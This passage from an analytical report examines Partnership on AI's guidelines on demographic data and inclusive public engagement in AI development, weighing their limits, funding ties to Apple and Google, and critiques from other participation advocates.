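The workshops consulted experts, not a sample of the people whom Apple's test affects. Some participants probably belonged to the groups they studied or represented, and a disability advocate can spot harms that an engineer would miss. But experts can't establish whether ordinary users understand the opt-in screen, trust it or agree to share. The answers may also differ between groups. The paper cites US census research which found that a question about citizenship made people skip more questions and report fewer Hispanic household members. If some iPhone users are equally wary, changing epsilon won't bring them into the data. The paper recommends working with affected communities and paying them, in line with Park's four principles, but the study consulted only experts and advocates.

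Apple, a founding partner and funder of PAI, supplied the case, and the authors consulted its engineering, legal and marketing teams. The white paper discloses that an Apple employee sat on PAI's board. The annual report shows that Apple's Jerremy Holland became the board's chair in 2023, a more senior position than the disclosure suggests. The annual report also describes the paper as published "in collaboration with" Apple, while the paper itself is presented as the independent work of PAI's staff.

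PAI paid for the entire study, including the workshops, and the main conclusion, that Apple's chosen technique is insufficient, doesn't favor the company. The bigger weakness is the lack of evidence on how well the technique worked. Several participants praised Apple's 90-day limit, its clear explanation to users and its oversight of queries. But PAI said it was not assessing whether the technique had succeeded for Apple, and the paper doesn't report how many users opted in or whether the test found any bias. Readers can judge the design but can't tell whether it would catch unfair treatment of a small group.

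### The later guidelines on demographic data

*Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, by McCullough and Villeneuve, covers the whole process of collecting, using and deleting such data rather than a single technique. Park was not an author, but the acknowledgements thank her as a colleague. A working group that included staff from Apple and Google DeepMind met monthly from January 2023 to March 2024 to help draft the text. PAI invited public comments from May to December 2024 and released the final version in 2025.

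The guidelines rest on "data justice", which they define as people's individual and collective right to choose whether, when, how and for what purpose a dataset represents them. The collective right matters because one person's refusal can't stop a company from drawing damaging conclusions about their community from other people's data.

McCullough and Villeneuve want people to consent by opting in for a limited time and a specific purpose, and to be able to change their minds. If the company can't fully remove someone's data later, it should tell them at the start. If a group with a history of mistreatment agrees less often than others, the company should find out why and correct the process. McCullough and Villeneuve admit that this takes resources and can shrink the sample. Apple's test already meets some of these conditions, with its opt-in screen, 90-day limit and off switch.

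The guidelines also go further than the white paper in giving people control. They describe four degrees of participation, from consulting people with questionnaires to letting them determine how the company runs the assessment. They recommend giving communities a clear way to contest the existence of a system they consider unjust, and halting a system whose bias the company can't correct. But these are "recommended practices", which go beyond the "baseline requirements". At the planning stage, a company can meet the baseline by gathering affected communities' views indirectly, for instance through literature reviews, without speaking to anyone affected.

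For groups too small to analyse without exposing them, McCullough and Villeneuve recommend interviews or focus groups. These would probably suit the 20 members of the sect better than a noisy count. A researcher could talk to all of them and might learn why applications failed as well as how often. But the members would have to tell the researcher that they belong to the sect, so they would again need the kind of trust that local noise makes unnecessary.

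Partnership on AI's *Creating Equitable AI Systems with the Participatory & Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* announced the final version of the guidelines. It credited Research ICT Africa and a Google research roundtable with improving the text, but named no company that had put them into practice. By then PAI had ended its programme on demographic data and algorithmic fairness, and planned to use the findings in its other work, including its projects on public participation.

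## How far can company-run engagement give the public power over AI?

PAI's main product on public participation is the *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, a set of web pages and a downloadable guide for companies that build or use AI systems. Park was its lead author. In 2022 she had asked developers to address power asymmetries but hadn't said what their policies should contain. The Guidance is much more practical, but companies still decide how much power to share.

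### How PAI wrote the Guidance

PAI convened the Global Task Force for Inclusive AI in 2023. Park lists 18 outside members in *About PAI's Guidance for Inclusive AI*. Six worked at IBM, Google, Apple, Intel or eBay, and most of the rest at universities, research institutes and advocacy groups. The members included Emanuel Moss of Intel Labs, a co-author of the 2020 paper that called design justice almost an oxymoron in a corporate setting, and Apple's Jerremy Holland, the chair of PAI's board. PAI picked people with long experience of public engagement in business settings and left out members of newly formed corporate teams, because it wanted advice based on practices already tried.

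By September 2024 PAI was inviting comments on a draft, then called *Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI*. It paired each of eight best practices with a "guardrail" describing the opposite behaviour and the harm it could do. Researchers and practitioners tried out the draft at a workshop at CSCW 2024, an academic conference on how people work together through computers. The call for participants, *Practicing Inclusivity in AI*, asked how people might apply such guidance, deliberately or not, in ways that hurt the communities they invite. For instance, a company could follow all the advice on recruitment and pay, then advertise the result as community approval.

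The draft covered six situations, including market research, data collection and user testing. In April 2025, Partnership on AI released the final version, *Guidance for Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement*, which covers five. One of them, oversight, is new and matters for power. It means that outsiders monitor a system after its release. For example, a community panel, which the students in the A-level case didn't have, might help a company judge users' complaints.

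Park acknowledges that every Task Force member works professionally in AI or digital technology, has expert standing with technology companies, and earns more than a living wage while working on these subjects. Few of the people whom companies consult are in that position. She adds that most members belong to marginalized groups and work closely with their communities. That probably made the advice better, but no community elected them. Partnership on AI's *Purpose of the Guidelines*, part of the 2024 draft, also states that most members lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. PAI invited people from marginalized communities to comment on the draft, but its acknowledgements don't show how many did.

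PAI paid for the project, including fees for some Task Force members. The MacArthur Foundation provided a venue and meals for one working session, and Google paid for travel for the PAI staff and Task Force members who hosted the CSCW workshop. Google Research also hosted online feedback sessions. Google's travel money is probably a smaller source of influence than the half of PAI's general budget that comes from corporations.

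### Advice for three kinds of reader

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Business Leaders* makes the familiar commercial case for public engagement, based on reputation, trust and sales. It puts the usual cost at "hundreds of thousands rather than millions", but gives no example of a company that has spent this much or of what it got in return. It recommends that executives allow more time, hire people with the right skills and pay participants, but it doesn't call for them to hand over any particular decision.

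Partnership on AI's 20-page guide introduces practitioners new to the subject to the people involved and the questions to settle before an engagement. Partnership on AI openly acknowledges that the company is in charge. The company can start or end an engagement whenever it likes, and it keeps the data and insights to use as it sees fit. Participants can choose whether to take part, but may have little or no control over what happens to their contributions. The guide also lists questions that could change this arrangement, including whether people can join without signing a non-disclosure agreement, own the data, withdraw consent after the engagement ends, or veto the product. A company can answer no to all of these and still have used the guide as intended.

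Partnership on AI's *Custom Guidance for Developers and Deployers Experienced with Public Engagement* is an interactive tool in which the user picks one of three types of AI model and one of five purposes. For example, fraud-detection software that a company is considering selling to banks would count as a specialised, narrow-purpose model. The banks would be the customers, and account holders wrongly flagged by the software would be impacted non-users. For a market study, the tool recommends recruiting such account holders as well as outspoken critics of the company, publishing the selection criteria, and leaving time for objections outside the agreed topic. It also advises the team to set limits in advance on what participants can change. An account holder could therefore argue that no bank should use the software, and the team could hear the objection and still proceed.

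### The values that bear on power

Partnership on AI's *Summary Guidance and Cautions* sets out nine values, each with assumptions to avoid and actions to take. Several are about running engagement competently, such as by training staff and making meetings accessible. Others limit what a company can expect from engagement or claim about it.

Participation can be coercive. People may feel they have to support whatever the company suggests, or keep their criticism to themselves. Employees, for example, may worry about their jobs. PAI advises teams to assess the risks to participants in advance and to agree, before recruiting anyone, on the purpose of the engagement and how they may use the findings. These steps can reduce the pressure in a meeting, but they do little for someone who depends on the company for income.

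Engagement also can't fix an inherently harmful product. PAI's examples of harm include AI weapons that kill people, pornographic deepfakes and constant surveillance through facial recognition. Inviting people to improve a system that will hurt them uses their own knowledge against them. If participants identify a clear harm, the company should have a process for reconsidering the project or withdrawing from it. But the company also judges whether the harm is clear. A police force and the residents of a neighbourhood it watches may disagree about whether a camera is harmful, and the manufacturer has a financial reason to side with the police.

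PAI warns against treating one participant as the voice of a group. A wheelchair user can explain how a product works for her, but she can't approve it on behalf of other disabled people. Companies should work with several groups and take disagreement within a community as a reason to ask more questions. This makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient spokesperson.

The most demanding value is that people should not have to participate to protect their rights or well-being. Someone with two jobs and a sick parent deserves a safe product even if she never attends a workshop. Those who do attend may suffer "participation fatigue", especially if one company after another asks them to describe the same painful experience. PAI therefore wants developers to study the harms that are already well understood and deal with them first. If companies took that value seriously, they would need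 safeguards that worked without anyone participating, and the Guidance relies on them to provide these voluntarily.

### Park's essay on the Paris summit

Park (2025) went further in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI Means Getting Stakeholder Engagement Right*, an essay published two months before the Guidance. She was responding to the Paris AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted on 10 and 11 February. One of the strongest messages she took from the summit was a call for looser regulation and more investment. Signatories to a statement there also promised more inclusive AI, but did not make clear how companies and governments would work with the people AI affects to achieve this.

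She argues that companies have "tremendous autonomy" over how they develop AI, including who takes part, and that they lack consistent incentives or guardrails to make them accountable to the public. PAI had already made this point in very similar words in *Who These Guidelines Are For*, another part of the 2024 draft, where it was a reason to write advice for companies. In the essay, Park calls for a "broader infrastructure" around engagement, with transparent decisions and systems that let the public hold decision-makers to their commitments without first having to trust the company.

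The Guidance tells a company to explain to participants what it did with their suggestions. The essay implies that participants should also be able to act if the company breaks a promise, but Park doesn't say how. A regulator could fine the company, a contract could let participants sue, and a union could organise a strike, but these are very different kinds of infrastructure and somebody would have to create them. Park also doesn't say whether the public should be able to stop a company that has made no promises.

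### Recruiting from the margins or drawing lots

PAI tells companies not to assume that representative samples are the "gold standard" for every kind of engagement. It recommends designing "from the margins", which means starting with the people developers are least likely to invite and who may face the greatest harm. The Guidance suggests reaching these people through organisations they already trust.

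Other advocates of public participation prefer to choose people by lot, as courts do for juries. *The Participatory Turn* (Davies and Tennison, 2025) describes the People's Panel on AI, which the authors' organisation, Connected by Data, ran alongside the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Eleven randomly selected members of the British public learned about AI governance and proposed actions for industry, academia and government. Davies and Tennison argue that AI should not reshape public services and workplaces without a legitimate mandate and democratic control. They weren't replying to Park, but their case for the panel suggests an objection to recruiting people from marginalised groups. If the company chooses whom to hear, it can choose people who are unlikely to criticise it, and even if it chooses honestly, it can't learn from them what the wider public would accept.

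But a small lottery will usually miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that a random panel of 11 includes at least one member is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. With 100 people, the chance rises to 63%, but one member of a large assembly may struggle to be heard. Under PAI's own rule, she couldn't speak for the group anyway. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but they then have to decide which groups count, much as a company does when it recruits from marginalised groups.

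The two methods suit different questions. To find out why a speech recogniser fails people with a stammer, a company should talk to people who stammer, and a cross-section of the public would be nearly useless. Everyone has a stake in whether the police may run facial recognition in every railway station, so choosing participants by lottery has a much better claim to legitimacy there. PAI objects only to treating representative samples as best for *all* engagement, so the Guidance leaves room for both methods. Davies and Tennison also praise engineers who design AI tools with grassroots communities in Namibia. Neither method obliges anyone to act on the advice, and Davies and Tennison concede that projects like theirs remain marginal.

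### Who keeps the final decision

The Guidance describes an ideal world in which affected communities would have the authority to reject harmful technologies, but PAI adds that "these are not our current circumstances". It hopes to improve engagement within the present system, where companies make the final decision.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, think this ambition is too low. They compare AI to infrastructure such as utilities and schools, and argue that the people who live with it should help govern it. They also argue that communities have a claim to collectively own and manage the data AI companies depend on, because the public produces it together. They want local AI councils, public audits and cooperatively run data systems that could set the aims of AI as well as correct its faults.

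Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" ranks forms of involvement by how much power citizens get, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein classes consultation as tokenism because officials can listen and then do as they please. Mushkani and colleagues adapt the ladder into four tiers for AI. They put participation led by private companies in the second tier, just above the one for consumers who can do little more than fill in a survey. Most of what the Guidance recommends would belong in that second tier.

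PAI reasonably answers that refusing to improve consultation until communities have real authority would leave them with even less influence in the meantime. Full power-sharing takes money and changes to how a company is run, and some participants don't want to attend meetings every week. PAI also advises companies to be honest with people about how little their participation can change, and to look for chances to give them more say. Mushkani and colleagues also accept some practical limits, acknowledging that fair representation is hard to define across diverse communities and that fields like healthcare need technical oversight and legal accountability.

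Representation is a problem for the Guidance's ideal too, because if no participant can speak for a community, it isn't clear who could reject a product on its behalf. An elected council or a union could, since the people they represent can choose and remove their leaders. PAI includes unions among the groups a company might consult, but notes that they may see the company as an opponent. A union's power doesn't depend entirely on the company's goodwill, as an advisory panel's does.

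A company could still give up some control now, especially to a group that has something it needs. If a developer wanted recordings from the few thousand speakers of a minority language, for example, the speakers could refuse to provide them without a contract that lets them veto certain uses. PAI's tool suggests a step in this direction, "data dividends" for people who contribute to a dataset. The account holders in the fraud-detection example have no such leverage, because the bank already has their data and the software company would lose nothing if they stopped taking part. For people in their position, better consultation is unlikely to be enough without outside rules.

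### What companies have done

Shortly before the Guidance, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) reported on interviews with nine practitioners in commercial AI labs and three outside experts on participation. The practitioners saw participation as a way to make technology benefit society, but their labs used it only occasionally and without consistent standards. Participation took a lot of time and money, managers had other incentives, commercial secrecy limited what staff could share, and some practitioners felt cut off from the teams that built the products. The study also cites company cuts that made things worse, with Meta dissolving its responsible innovation team in 2022 and Microsoft laying off its ethics and society team in 2023.

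Lara Groves, first author on the academic paper behind this study, joined the Task Force, and the Guidance addresses many of the same obstacles. It recommends that companies budget for participation, adjust their schedules and reward staff who do the work. These remedies are sensible for a company that already wants to involve the public, but they don't give a manager a reason to delay a profitable launch. The interviewees also had trouble with general-purpose models, which have no clear use and therefore no clear set of affected people. PAI's tool has a separate category for these models, but companies still have to work out whom to invite.

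Twelve interviews from 2023 can't show what companies do now. Later research is only partly about companies, but it gives little sign that participants have gained control. *RelAItionship Building*, the 2025 paper on recruitment, draws on 37 participatory AI projects and interviews with five people who had worked on such projects, four of them academics. Researchers or practitioners usually chose whom to approach, most often the system's future users or the people who supplied and labelled its data. Most participation took place while teams were preparing datasets or after they had deployed the system, when its purpose was usually already settled. The team behind one tool for healthcare workers left out patients, partly because they were hard to involve. The paper also cites a 2024 study of practitioners in companies and other organisations, 70% of whom said their samples were not inclusive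 enough.

There seems to be no public record of a company using the Guidance or changing a product because of it. PAI's launch announcement names no adopter, and its report on 2025 lists the Guidance among the year's publications without giving an example of its use. Some companies may have used it privately, and according to the advice to business leaders, successes get less publicity than failures. But PAI has shown that it can collect this kind of evidence. Eighteen organisations that support its framework on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, submitted case studies of their work. A few similar case studies of the Guidance, listing what participants asked for and what the company changed, would show much more than further endorsements of participation.

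Some newer PAI work on listening to people is about employees rather than the wider public, and it isn't evidence that the Guidance has worked. In June 2026, *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* announced two case studies of how employers introduce AI tools at work. *AI Is Reshaping Our Jobs*, from December 2025, describes an earlier project on employees' views, which drew on a separate set of guidelines about AI and shared prosperity.

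### PAI's programme in 2026

Partnership on AI (PAI) still listed Park's former programme, Inclusive Research & Design, on its website for part of 2026. By September PAI had a new list of research areas, including labour, safety, public policy and "AI & Human Connection", that did not include the programme, and it was still missing in October. PAI has apparently not announced that the programme closed or explained the change, so it may have ended or become part of other work.

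PAI still publishes on the subject, including posts over the summer on AI bias against LGBTQIA+ people and on building systems that work for everyone. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay (2026), contrasted a G7 meeting of political leaders and technology executives with a more broadly based UN scientific panel. But the Guidance needs updating as AI changes, and its examples of chatbots still include Bard, a name Google dropped in 2024. PAI promised to keep updating it, but Park has left and her programme is no longer on the list, so it's unclear who will.
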